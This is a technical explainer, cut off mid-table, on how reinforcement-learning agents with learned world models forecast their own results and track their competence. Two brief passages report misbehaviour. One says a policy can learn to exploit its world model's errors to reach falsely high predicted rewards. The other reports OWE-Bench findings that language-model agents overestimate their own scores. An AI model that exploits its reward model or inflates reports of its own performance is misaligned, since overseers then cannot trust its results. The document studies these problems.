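# How agents with learned world models forecast their own results and monitor their own competence

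## How agents learn a world model and act inside it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A world model is a learned model, usually a neural network, that predicts what follows from an action, including the reward. An agent can use it to try out actions in simulation before taking them, and can learn from simulated as well as real experience. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers also use the term for video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict actions and observations together. The narrower sense is the useful one for an agent that must judge itself, because the agent can use predicted rewards to forecast its own score and later compare that forecast with the score it gets.

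Engineers built world models so that agents could learn from less data and plan ahead. Forecasts of the agent's own results are a by-product, and their usefulness depends on what the model learns to predict and what data it learns from.

### A task, a score and a critic

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) set an agent the goal of obtaining a diamond in a freshly generated world in the video game Minecraft. The agent must first obtain eleven other items, from a log and a plank up to an iron pickaxe. Each of the twelve items earns a reward of +1 the first time the agent obtains it in an episode. The reward falls by 0.01 for each heart of health the agent loses and rises by 0.01 for each heart it regains. The episode ends when the agent dies or after 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes at 20 steps a second.

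The return is the sum of these rewards, so an agent that collects nine items and then dies has a return of roughly 9. The agent in this experiment averaged 9.1 after 100 million training steps and obtained a diamond in 0.4% of episodes. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in the current situation. A second network, the critic, estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its current policy.

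Most algorithms also shrink rewards that lie further off. The discounted return from time $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

with $\gamma = 0.997$ in the Minecraft agent. Suppose the policy reliably obtains iron ore five seconds from now and nothing else for several minutes. Five seconds is 100 steps, and $0.997^{100}$ is about 0.74, so a good critic should output about 0.74. A reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its face value. The critic's number and the episode score are therefore quite different quantities, and anyone who compares a forecast with a result has to check that both use the same discount.

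Competence is how well the current policy would actually perform in a given situation, measured against a stated standard, such as obtaining the iron pickaxe before dying. The critic's output is at best evidence of competence.

### One step of the latent world model

The Minecraft agent is DreamerV3, the third version of a family of agents that learn their behaviour mostly in simulation. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Its world model, a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), predicts in a compact internal representation, which takes far less computation than predicting whole images.

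At each time step, a recurrent network computes the model's memory, the recurrent state $h_t$, from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The dynamics predictor uses only this memory to output a probability distribution over the next code, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$. The encoder then combines the memory with the new image $x_t$ and outputs a better informed distribution over the same code, $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, from which the model draws $z_t$. The memory and the code make up the latent state, which three other networks take as input. A reward head predicts the reward $r_t$, a continue head predicts whether the episode goes on ($c_t = 1$) or ends ($c_t = 0$), and a decoder reconstructs the image.

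*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the RSSM, which combines a deterministic memory with a randomly drawn code, in an agent named PlaNet. The researchers also tested each part alone and found that good planning required both. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its inaccuracies. A purely random model has trouble retaining information over many steps.

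Training adjusts all these networks at once, on sequences of recorded experience, to make a single loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathrm{E}_{q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\right)\right]$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ grows when the heads assign low probability to the image, reward and continuation flag that occurred. The dynamics loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the dynamics predictor's distribution towards the encoder's, so that the model learns to predict the code before the image arrives. The representation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. The dynamics and representation losses both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies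 from another, and both stop affecting training once the divergence falls below a small threshold. Without the threshold, training could settle on codes that are trivial to predict because they carry no information.

Predicting reward is only one part of this loss. When Hafner and colleagues removed individual learning signals on 14 tasks, they found that performance depended mainly on image reconstruction and less on the reward and value signals. That suits an agent that has to learn from sparse rewards. It also means that the code mainly summarizes how things look, so a forecast of results has to rely on whatever information about reward that summary retains.

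DreamerV3 starts its reward head and critic with output weights of zero, because randomly initialised ones can predict large rewards and delay learning. An untrained DreamerV3 therefore forecasts a return of zero everywhere. Once training has changed the weights, nothing pulls the forecast back to zero in states the agent has never visited.

### Learning a policy from 15-step rollouts

The policy network (the "actor") and the critic learn from rollouts imagined in the world model. Since the first version of Dreamer, in *Dream to Control* (2019), these rollouts have started from latent states computed from the agent's past experience. At each step, the actor chooses an action and the world model predicts the next latent state and its reward. DreamerV3 repeats this for 15 steps without taking in or generating any images.

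Fifteen steps of Minecraft last three quarters of a second. Nearly all the rewards that matter come later, so the critic has to fill in the rest. For each imagined step DreamerV3 computes a blend known as the λ-return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left(0.05\,v_t + 0.95\,G_{t+1}\right)$$

Here $G_t$ is the λ-return, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, and the weight of 0.95 is λ. The calculation works backwards from the last imagined state, where the critic's estimate stands in for all later rewards. If the episode does not end before that state, this final estimate still has a weight of about 0.44 in the return computed for the first step. A Dreamer forecast therefore depends largely on the critic, in addition to a short simulation.

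The critic learns to predict these λ-returns, so it learns partly from its own output. A second loss, with a weight of 0.3, also trains it on recorded sequences with the rewards the environment actually gave. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions whose λ-return exceeded the critic's estimate and less likely to choose those whose λ-return fell short, with a small bonus for keeping some randomness in its choices.

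When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples actions directly from the actor network, without simulating future steps. Forecasting its own results therefore requires running the world model forward as an extra computation. Without the critic, forecasting a full Minecraft episode could require a rollout of 36,000 steps, whereas the model's rollouts during policy training are at most 15 steps long.

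### Rollouts with and without new observations

The RSSM's distribution over the code from memory alone is called the prior, and the one that also takes the new image into account is called the posterior. They correspond to the two steps of classical state estimation, which Zhu describes for systems with known dynamics. The prediction step carries the estimate forward through the last action, and the update step corrects it with the new observation.

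A rollout can therefore run in two ways. In a posterior-informed rollout, the encoder corrects the latent state at every step with a real observation. This happens both while the agent acts and while the world model trains. In a prior rollout, the model receives no observation after the start and uses its own predicted codes instead. Imagination always uses prior rollouts, as *DreamTest* (2026), a method for finding the failures of trained agents, states explicitly.

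The difference between prior and posterior-informed rollouts matters when a study reports that an agent predicts its rewards well. In a posterior-informed rollout, the reward head receives a latent state that already includes the image from the moment of the reward. Predicting the reward is then closer to recognising it than to forecasting it, so only a prior rollout tests whether the agent can forecast its rewards.

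Hafner and colleagues tested what DreamerV3's prior can predict by giving the model five images from an unseen video, of a maze in one case and a four-legged robot in the other, and having it predict the next 45 frames without further images. The predictions showed that the model had learned the structure of both environments. But the model was also given the actions for all 45 frames, whereas an agent forecasting its own results has to use its policy to pick each action from a predicted state. An error in that state can lead to an action the agent would never otherwise have taken, which leads to another wrong state.

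Training does little to prepare the model to predict many steps ahead without new images. The dynamics loss compares the prior and posterior only one step ahead, starting each time from a state that a real image has just corrected. "Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels", the paper that introduced PlaNet, points out that a model with perfect one-step predictions would also make perfect long ones. But when capacity is limited, the model that is best at one-step predictions is generally not the best at longer ones. The paper proposes an additional loss for longer predictions, which helped several kinds of model, though the final RSSM agent does not use it.

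### Agents that leave out the image

Some agents neither reconstruct images nor train a policy in imagination. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) present an agent for continuous control, such as moving robot limbs, and run it on 104 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. It has no decoder, so the code it computes from each observation only has to support predictions of the next code, the reward and the value. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) justifies omitting the decoder on the grounds that recovering the raw observation takes a lot of computation and many of its details are irrelevant to control. TD-MPC2 also plans at decision time. According to *Dream-MPC* (2026), the planner samples candidate action sequences, adds some from a learned policy, refines the set over several rounds, carries out only the first action and then plans again. A forecast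 of the agent's behaviour therefore has to account for the planner, because the policy network alone would behave somewhat differently.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict a vector of features of the next observation rather than its pixels. They need some safeguard against collapse, in which the features become constant and so perfectly predictable. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaces DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with a predictor of this type. On Crafter, a lightweight relative of Minecraft, the new agent scored 16.2%, against 14.5% for the original DreamerV3 and 3.2% for an agent with neither loss. The difference between the first two is within the spread between runs, and the new agent's total reward was lower, 9.8 against 11.7, so the two seem roughly tied. Leaving out the decoder makes an agent's forecasts harder to check, because people can't interpret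 a feature vector by eye. Hauri and Zenke trained a separate decoder just to make their illustrations.

### From 1990 to Dreamer 4

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces modern work on world models to a 1990 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller learns with the help of a model of its environment. Ha and Schmidhuber revived the design in *World Models* (2018), using an image encoder, a recurrent network that predicted the encoder's output, and a controller. In a VizDoom task where the agent must dodge monsters' fireballs, the controller trained entirely in a "dream", a simulation of the game generated by the recurrent network, and then worked in the actual game without further training.

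PlaNet followed later in 2018. It introduced the RSSM and planned at every step, without a policy network or a critic. Dreamer added both in 2019. DreamerV2 surpassed human performance on Atari games, and DreamerV3 worked across very different domains with a single configuration. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaced the RSSM with a transformer and learned entirely from a fixed dataset of recorded play. It obtained diamonds in Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. Such an agent starts its first real episode without ever having tested its forecasts against rewards earned by its own policy.

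In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) criticized existing controllers for using their world models' predictions without accounting for their reliability. He added a confidence module, which has no counterpart among DreamerV3's components. This second network receives the same input as the world model and learns how reliable the model's prediction will be. It could be trained to predict either the probability that the prediction is wrong or the expected size of the error, for the prediction as a whole or for each component separately.

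Schmidhuber wanted to use the module for exploration. An earlier version of his system had rewarded the agent for reaching situations that the model predicted badly, on the theory that it should gather data there. This fails in an environment with random elements, because the agent keeps returning to the noise, where predictions never improve. He therefore rewarded changes in reliability instead. He tested this in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, and the model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. However, the module assessed only predictions of the next input, not how well the agent would do at a task.

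### Two kinds of uncertainty

Schmidhuber's agent had to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, now called aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, such as the random reactions in the 100-state world, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or an imperfect model, and more data could reduce it. The deterministic reactions, for example, were uncertain only until the model had learned them. A network that learns the expected error, as the 1991 module could, combines both kinds in a single estimate.

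DreamerV3 represents aleatoric uncertainty fairly directly. Its codes are sampled at random, so repeated rollouts from the same starting point differ, and its critic outputs a distribution over possible returns, though the agent normally uses only the mean. Neither spread measures epistemic uncertainty. The critic's loss fits its distribution to the returns that occur in training, and nothing in that loss makes the distribution widen in situations that training never covered. Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires an additional method, such as training several models separately and using their disagreement to identify where training data was lacking.

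Epistemic uncertainty should be greatest out of distribution, in situations unlike the model's training data. The PlaNet paper lists overconfident predictions in such situations among the main difficulties of planning with a learned model. An agent can encounter them without leaving its training environment. The Minecraft agent finds diamonds, its last milestone, in only 0.4% of episodes, so its reward head and critic have few examples of that milestone to learn from. As the policy improves, it also leads the agent to states missing from the old recordings. PlaNet dealt with this by using its partly trained model to collect new episodes throughout training, which is no longer possible once training stops.

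### The argument for self-monitoring

The case that an agent can use its world model to judge its own competence goes in four steps.

1. The agent can forecast the results of its own policy. The policy supplies the actions, the world model supplies the latent states and rewards that follow, and the critic covers what lies beyond the last simulated step. (A separate network that predicts success directly can do the same job.)

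2. Comparison with the rewards obtained exposes bad forecasts. The measure is the return gap, the return obtained minus the return forecast. It comes only after the event, and chance produces gaps of its own, so a single bad episode proves little about the forecaster.

3. Where experience is lacking, the forecast carries a usable sign of doubt. The agent needs this step if it is to react before a failure. It is also the step that ordinary training does least to secure, since none of DreamerV3's losses trains a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

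4. So a low forecast or high doubt marks low competence. A low forecast fits a situation that the model represents well and the policy handles badly, or one in which the odds are simply poor. High doubt fits a situation in which the forecast deserves little weight, whatever its value. The dangerous case is a high forecast with little doubt attached that ends in failure, and imagined rollouts do tend to err on the side of optimism.

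## How an agent forecasts its own results

An outcome forecast is an agent's prediction of its own return, or of its chance of success, under its current policy. The agent makes it before the rewards arrive. The true value it aims at is

$$J_\pi(s_0) = \mathrm{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting situation, $\pi$ is the policy that picks every action, $T$ is the number of steps, and the expectation averages over everything that chance might do in the real environment. If the agent can only pass or fail, a 1 for success or a 0 for failure takes the place of the sum, and $J_\pi$ becomes the probability of success. The correct number changes with the start, the horizon, the discount and the standard of success.

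### The policy in the loop

A world model alone predicts which states follow from given actions, but not which actions the agent will take. It can predict perfectly how a pole tips when the cart beneath it moves left without predicting whether the agent will move the cart left. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, keep the world model separate from the policy. They train the model on random actions so that it isn't tied to a particular task, and can then combine it with any policy to forecast that policy's results.

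The best attainable return, $\max_\pi J_\pi(s_0)$, equals the agent's own expected return only when the agent's policy is optimal. A forecast of a chess beginner's results should be low even from a position that a master would win. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, simulated an agent with an optimal policy, a delivery vehicle that has to cross a road network while evading a pursuer. In 10,000 simulated runs of one typical problem, the pursuer caught the vehicle slightly more often than the vehicle reached its goal. No other policy would have earned more reward on average, so the low forecast reflected a hard task.

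Many agents also score individual actions. The score, usually written $Q(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The outcome forecast is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action. Some studies of language-model agents instead score each step by the probability that it is correct. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rejects that target because a long task has many valid solution paths, so it is unclear what would make a single step correct. It trains the agent to output the probability that the whole episode will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

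Because $J_\pi$ depends on the policy, a forecast becomes outdated when the policy changes. Suppose a robot arm pushes a ball to its target in 40% of attempts, and in 80% after another day of training. The old forecast of 40% is now far too low, even though the physics has not changed and a perfect world model would need no update. Changes in the environment also make forecasts outdated. To handle this, *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) has the agent repeat its forecast when an observation is improbable under the model.

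### Rolling the policy forward

The most direct way to make a forecast is to run the policy inside the world model, with the same kind of imagined rollout that trains a Dreamer agent. The agent starts $N$ rollouts from its present latent state and averages the returns:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,\hat{r}_t^{(n)} + \gamma^{H} v\big(\hat{s}_H^{(n)}\big)\right]$$

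The hats mark predictions, and $v$ is the critic's estimate of the return after step $H$. A rollout that covers the whole task does not need $v$. The agent also has to predict when the episode ends, or it will keep counting rewards past the end of the imagined episode.

This method requires both a world model that stays accurate for many steps and the agent's exact rule for choosing actions, including any planner. After a policy change, the agent can update its forecast by running the rollouts again. The rollouts also produce whole trajectories, which show how the returns are spread and where the failures happen. However, the method takes a lot of computation, since a hundred full Minecraft episodes would require 3.6 million steps of the model.

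Rollouts become less accurate as the model's errors compound. If the policy was trained inside the same model, it may also have learned to reach states where the model wrongly predicts high rewards, which makes the forecast too optimistic.

A robot can also simulate a task by sampling from performance distributions instead of predicting the task's physics, as *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) describes. The results include the likelihood of success, the most probable point of failure and the expected time to completion.

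### Reading the critic

An agent with a critic can already estimate its discounted return with one pass through a network. But the critic must be updated when the policy changes. DreamerV3 updates its critic as the policy changes during training, but if someone later swapped in another policy, the critic would still estimate the old policy's return.

Discounting makes a critic's output hard to read as a chance of success. If a task's only reward is 1 for finishing and the discount is 0.997 per step, an output of 0.5 could correspond to certain success 231 steps from now or an even chance of success immediately.

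Israelsen and colleagues raise three further objections to judging competence by the value function, which a critic approximates. First, the value function gives only the average return. An even chance of −5 or 25 has the same average as a guaranteed 10, but only the gamble can end below zero. Second, reward scales are partly arbitrary, because a designer can multiply all rewards by a positive constant without changing which behaviour is best. Any threshold for "competent" would have to change with the scale. Third, setting a threshold for every state of a large task is impractical. A critic that outputs a distribution over returns addresses only the first objection.

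The critic may also be wrong even about the average. It learns partly from its own estimates, so an error at a late state can spread to the states that lead there, and a single number doesn't show where the error came from.

### Training an output to predict success

The agent can instead learn the forecast directly. Designers add an output $c$ to one of its networks, label each finished episode $Y=1$ for success or $Y=0$ for failure, and train the output to minimize the loss $-Y\log c-(1-Y)\log(1-c)$. The loss is smallest when $c$ equals the frequency of success among episodes that the network does not distinguish. Computing $c$ takes very little computation and requires neither a reward model nor a long rollout.

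Conlon and colleagues point out that classifiers of good and poor behaviour need labelled examples of both, which may be difficult or impossible to collect in many real applications. For example, a robot that must not fall down a staircase can't fall repeatedly to provide training data. The labels also depend on the policy that was acting when they were collected, so a much improved policy needs new episodes. Finally, the classifier's output covers only one definition of success, whereas a stored set of rollouts lets the user check a different deadline without retraining.

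Cao et al. (2023) note that a model can separate successes from failures perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if a model outputs 0.99 before every success and 0.90 before every failure, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but a robot that goes ahead whenever the output exceeds 0.5 will always go ahead, even before failures.

Language-model agents can forecast their results in words without special training, but one recent test suggests that these forecasts tend to be too high. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own finished run and forecast the score its work would get on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was 13 to 40 points too high, even though the prompt asked for the main risk.

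### From one observation to outcome probabilities

The 2022 study by Acharya and colleagues works out the rollout method in full. Their world model is a recurrent variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that turns random codes into plausible data and has a memory for what came earlier. At each step, an encoder reads the states and actions so far and outputs a distribution $q$ over a code $z_t$. A decoder takes the same history and a code drawn from $q$, and predicts the next state. Training minimises

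$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(-\mathrm{E}_{q}\big[\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t},z_t)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t})\,\|\,p(z_t)\big]\Big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the next state. The second keeps the encoder's codes close to a simple distribution $p(z_t)$ chosen in advance. If the second term dominates early in training, the codes can end up carrying no information, so the researchers gradually raise its weight $\beta$ from 0 to a value above 1. After training, they discard the encoder and draw codes from $p(z_t)$.

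The random codes let the model represent distinct outcomes of the same situation. An arm swinging at a ball may hit it or narrowly miss, and a bell curve centred on the average would give the highest probability to a half-hit that never happens. With different codes, the decoder can produce a hit in one rollout and a miss in another.

The forecast then proceeds as follows.

1. The agent observes the real state $s_0$. It receives no further observations.
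2. A planner proposes $M$ candidate action sequences, each $h$ steps long.
3. A separate, deterministic recurrent network predicts the states that each sequence would lead to, and the task's reward function scores them.
4. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and the recurrent VAE draws the next state.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the task's time limit $T$, which completes one trajectory.
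6. The agent generates $N$ trajectories in this way, all from the same $s_0$, and applies the user's criterion to each. The share that meet it is the forecast probability.

The planner uses most of the computation because it runs the planning network for $N \times T \times M \times h$ steps. With 100 trajectories of 120 steps and, say, 200 candidate sequences of ten steps, that is 24 million network steps.

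This world model predicts only states. The designers supply the reward function, and the user defines success by a test on the states, so the method doesn't have to learn to predict reward. This removes one source of error that affects agents like DreamerV3. The user can also test the same trajectories for several outcomes. For one starting position of a ball-pushing robot, the researchers used 100 trajectories to produce forecasts such as "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds" and a 4% chance that the ball would exceed 0.8 metres per second.

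### Results on CartPole and Pusher

Acharya and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for a whole episode, and the state consists of four numbers. In Pusher, an arm with two joints must push a ball to a target while keeping the ball's speed low, and the state consists of 12 numbers. Both tasks also had versions with random noise in the actions. In another version of Pusher, the arm's strength varied between 50% and 100%, but the state did not include it.

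The experiments compared the recurrent VAE with two simpler models. A deterministic recurrent network has a memory but predicts a single future, so its forecast probability of success is always 0 or 1. A probabilistic multilayer perceptron (MLP), common in model-based reinforcement learning, outputs a bell curve over the next state but has no memory. Each model's forecasts were graded by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Each task had 1,000 forecasts.

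| Brier score | Recurrent VAE | Probabilistic MLP | Deterministic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.312 |
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, average | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

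The recurrent VAE had the best score in every row. The deterministic network forecasts only 0 or 1, so its Brier score is its error rate, and in noisy CartPole it was wrong nearly half the time. Without noise, all three models did about equally well on CartPole, so the VAE's advantage in the noisy version came from modeling randomness. In Pusher, the VAE was ahead even without noise.

The recurrent VAE also had the best calibration on Pusher. Its forecast probabilities were closer to the actual frequency of success than the other models' were, though the match was not perfect. The MLP's forecasts clustered near 0 and 1.

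The Brier scores are hard to judge because they come without the agent's actual success rates. If the arm succeeded in 90% of episodes, a forecaster that always predicted 90% would score 0.09, about the same as the VAE's Pusher average. The calibration result suggests that the VAE did more than predict a constant rate, but the scores alone aren't enough to show this.

The set-up also favored the method. The state consisted of 4 or 12 exact numbers that contained most of the information relevant to success, whereas an agent that works from images must first extract that information. Random actions were enough to explore these small tasks, but they would hardly ever lead to iron in Minecraft, let alone diamonds. The model also represented only aleatoric uncertainty, so it could not mark forecasts about unfamiliar situations as doubtful.

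### Adding epistemic uncertainty

The group worked on this last limitation within months. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained an ensemble of recurrent VAEs and measured uncertainty as entropy, in bits. They treated the average entropy of the members' individual predictions as aleatoric uncertainty. The pooled predictions have additional entropy when the members disagree, and they treated this excess as epistemic uncertainty.

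For Pusher with a 30-second limit, the forecast chance of success was 99.6% in the ordinary environment (with epistemic uncertainty of 0.376 bits), 75.2% with noisy actions (0.508 bits) and 84.3% from starting states outside the training range (0.690 bits). The probabilities alone would have made the unfamiliar states look safer than the noisy environment. Only the epistemic uncertainty showed that the model's training had covered those states least. The paper does not compare these forecasts with actual success rates, so their accuracy is unknown.

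A VAE that learns from too little data may treat its own errors as noise in the environment, and an ensemble then counts the same uncertainty twice. To avoid this, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, first trained an ensemble of ordinary recurrent networks. They then picked a member at random, subtracted its forecast from the observed trajectory and trained a VAE on the remainder. To forecast, they added a remainder generated by the VAE to the member's prediction.

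On 250 noisy Pusher scenarios, this "residual VAE" scored 0.072 with the full training data and 0.061 with a tenth of it. A VAE trained on whole trajectories, the design from 2022, scored 0.391 and 0.439, both worse than always predicting 50%. The year before, it had scored 0.119 on noisy Pusher. The two experiments used different scenarios and definitions of success, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the earlier result was fragile.

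In the second task, a simulated drone with 17 state variables and a payload of hidden weight had to reach a target in time. The residual VAE still beat the other models, scoring 0.190 with ample data and 0.245 with little, though 0.245 is barely better than a coin toss.

The subtraction also can't remove model errors that all members of the ensemble share. These errors stay in the remainder, and the VAE learns them as if they were chance.

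### Generalized Outcome Assessment

The probability of success alone does not distinguish a near miss from a disaster. Outcome assessment, part of a framework for machine self-confidence, also accounts for how far each simulated result lies above or below a minimum acceptable standard. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes the original form, which divides the expected excess over a reward threshold by the expected shortfall. With a threshold of 0, a gamble with equal odds of −5 and 25 has an expected excess of 12.5 and an expected shortfall of 2.5, so the ratio is 5.

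Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA) extends this to results other than reward, such as delivery times or the number of craters a robot hits. The designer sorts the possible outcomes into numbered classes $z$, from worst to best, and picks the lowest acceptable class $z^*$. The agent simulates the task, computes the share $P(z)$ of trajectories in each class, and forms the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_{z\ge z^*}(z-z^*+1)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z)\,P(z)}$$

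The +1 ensures that an outcome exactly at the threshold counts as a success. Since $\rho$ can grow without limit, a logistic function of its logarithm converts it to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{GOA}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ln\rho}}=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Israelsen and colleagues use the same curve, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, use the 0-to-1 scale but print the formula without the logarithm. As printed, the formula cannot give a value below 0.5, but their lowest label, "very bad confidence", covers values under 0.25, so they evidently meant to include the logarithm.

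Suppose outcomes fall into two classes, failure (0) and success (1), with $z^*=1$, and 72 of 100 imagined trajectories succeed. Then $\rho = 0.72/0.28 \approx 2.57$ and GOA is 0.72, the forecast probability of success. On the scale from −1 to 1, the same result is 0.44.

With more classes, GOA is no longer a probability. Suppose the ball reaches the target in class 2, moves but misses in class 1, and is never touched by the arm in class 0, with $z^*=2$. If all 28 failures are misses, GOA is still 0.72. If the arm never touches the ball in any of them, each failure counts double and GOA drops to 0.56, though the chance of success is the same. Splitting failures into finer classes can lower the score in the same way, so GOA values are comparable only between tasks with the same classes. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness of the original measure, which is that a moderately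 positive score can come either from likely small gains with a remote risk of a large loss or from a small chance of a very large gain.

People seem able to use a robot's reports of its own confidence. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 participants guide a simulated robot past craters, either steering it themselves or letting it drive. For each map, the robot ran 100 simulations of its policy and reported its confidence in words, from "very bad" to "very good". Teams failed significantly less often with these reports than without any, though they also abandoned more tasks. Some participants had a robot that replaced about half its chosen actions with random ones, but its simulations, as the paper describes them, followed the original policy, so its reports forecast the results of a policy it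 wasn't following.

### The precision of 72 in 100

The forecast of 0.72 has a sampling error, because another 100 trajectories from the same model would give a slightly different count. For independent trajectories, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72\times 0.28}{100}}\approx 0.045$$

so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.81. This interval describes what the model would predict if it ran forever. It does not measure how far the model's predictions are from reality. Suppose the model underestimates the friction under the ball, and the real arm succeeds only 40% of the time. All 100 trajectories share that mistake, and the true figure lies far outside the interval. Running 10,000 trajectories would shrink the standard error to 0.0045 and leave the forecast just as wrong.

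## Comparing forecast rewards with the rewards obtained

A real episode can reveal errors that all the agent's simulations share. Once the arm starts pushing the ball, the agent receives actual states and rewards and can compare them with its predictions. It can do this in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse because each measures a difference between a prediction and an observation.

### Four measures of error

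The one-step reward error is the reward obtained minus the reward the model predicted for the same state and action:

$$e_t = r_t - \hat{r}(s_t,a_t)$$

The agent can compute the error in its predicted reward as soon as the actual reward arrives. If a given state and action always earn the same reward, any error comes from the model. If rewards are partly random, a single error may be luck, and only the average over many visits can reveal a bad reward model. Because the prediction takes the action as given, a worse policy can cause reward errors only indirectly, by leading the agent into states for which the model had little training data. In a Dreamer agent, the error measures how well the model forecasts only if the prediction comes from a prior rollout.

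The temporal-difference (TD) error compares the critic's estimate before a step with the reward for that step plus the critic's estimate afterwards:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

An agent can compute the TD error after every step without a world model. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that, if the critic is exactly right, the TD error averaged over the possible next states equals the advantage of the chosen action, which is how much better that action is than the policy's average choice. The TD error is zero when it is also averaged over the policy's actions. A single nonzero TD error can therefore be due to chance, but an average that stays away from zero means that the critic doesn't fit the current policy and environment. The average turns negative if the policy has become worse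 since the critic learned its values.

The return gap, the return obtained minus the return forecast, is complete only when the episode ends. When the forecast came from the critic, the gap is the discounted sum of the TD errors:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t - v(s_0)$$

In an undiscounted episode, the TD errors add up to the return minus the critic's first estimate. Each later estimate appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and the critic's value after the end is zero. Suppose an episode has three steps, the critic's estimates are 5, 6 and 2, and the rewards are 1, 0 and 3. The TD errors are +2, −4 and +1. They add up to −1, which is the return of 4 minus the forecast of 5. This small total hides the drop of 4 at the second step.

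The return gap combines the effects of luck, errors in the model or critic, and changes in the policy. It is also noisy. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that estimates based on full returns include the noise of every reward in the episode, whereas a one-step TD error relies on a single prediction by the critic.

Surprise measures how improbable an observed state was under the model's prediction. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare 18 definitions from neuroscience and psychology. One of the simplest is 1 minus the predicted probability of what occurred. They distinguish measures of this kind of mismatch between prediction and observation from measures of the probability that the environment has changed. A rare event in a stable but noisy environment produces a large mismatch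 but may be poor evidence of a change.

An agent can measure surprise as soon as it observes the state, often before it loses any reward. But surprise does not depend on reward. Repainting a wall can make a robot's camera images highly surprising, while a change in the reward rules may cause no surprise.

| Measure | Available | Can it be luck? | What it reveals about the model | What it reveals about the policy |
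|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step reward error | After each reward | Only if rewards are random | Errors in predicted reward | Nothing directly |
| TD error | After each step | Yes | An average away from zero means a wrong or outdated critic | A negative average may mean worse actions |
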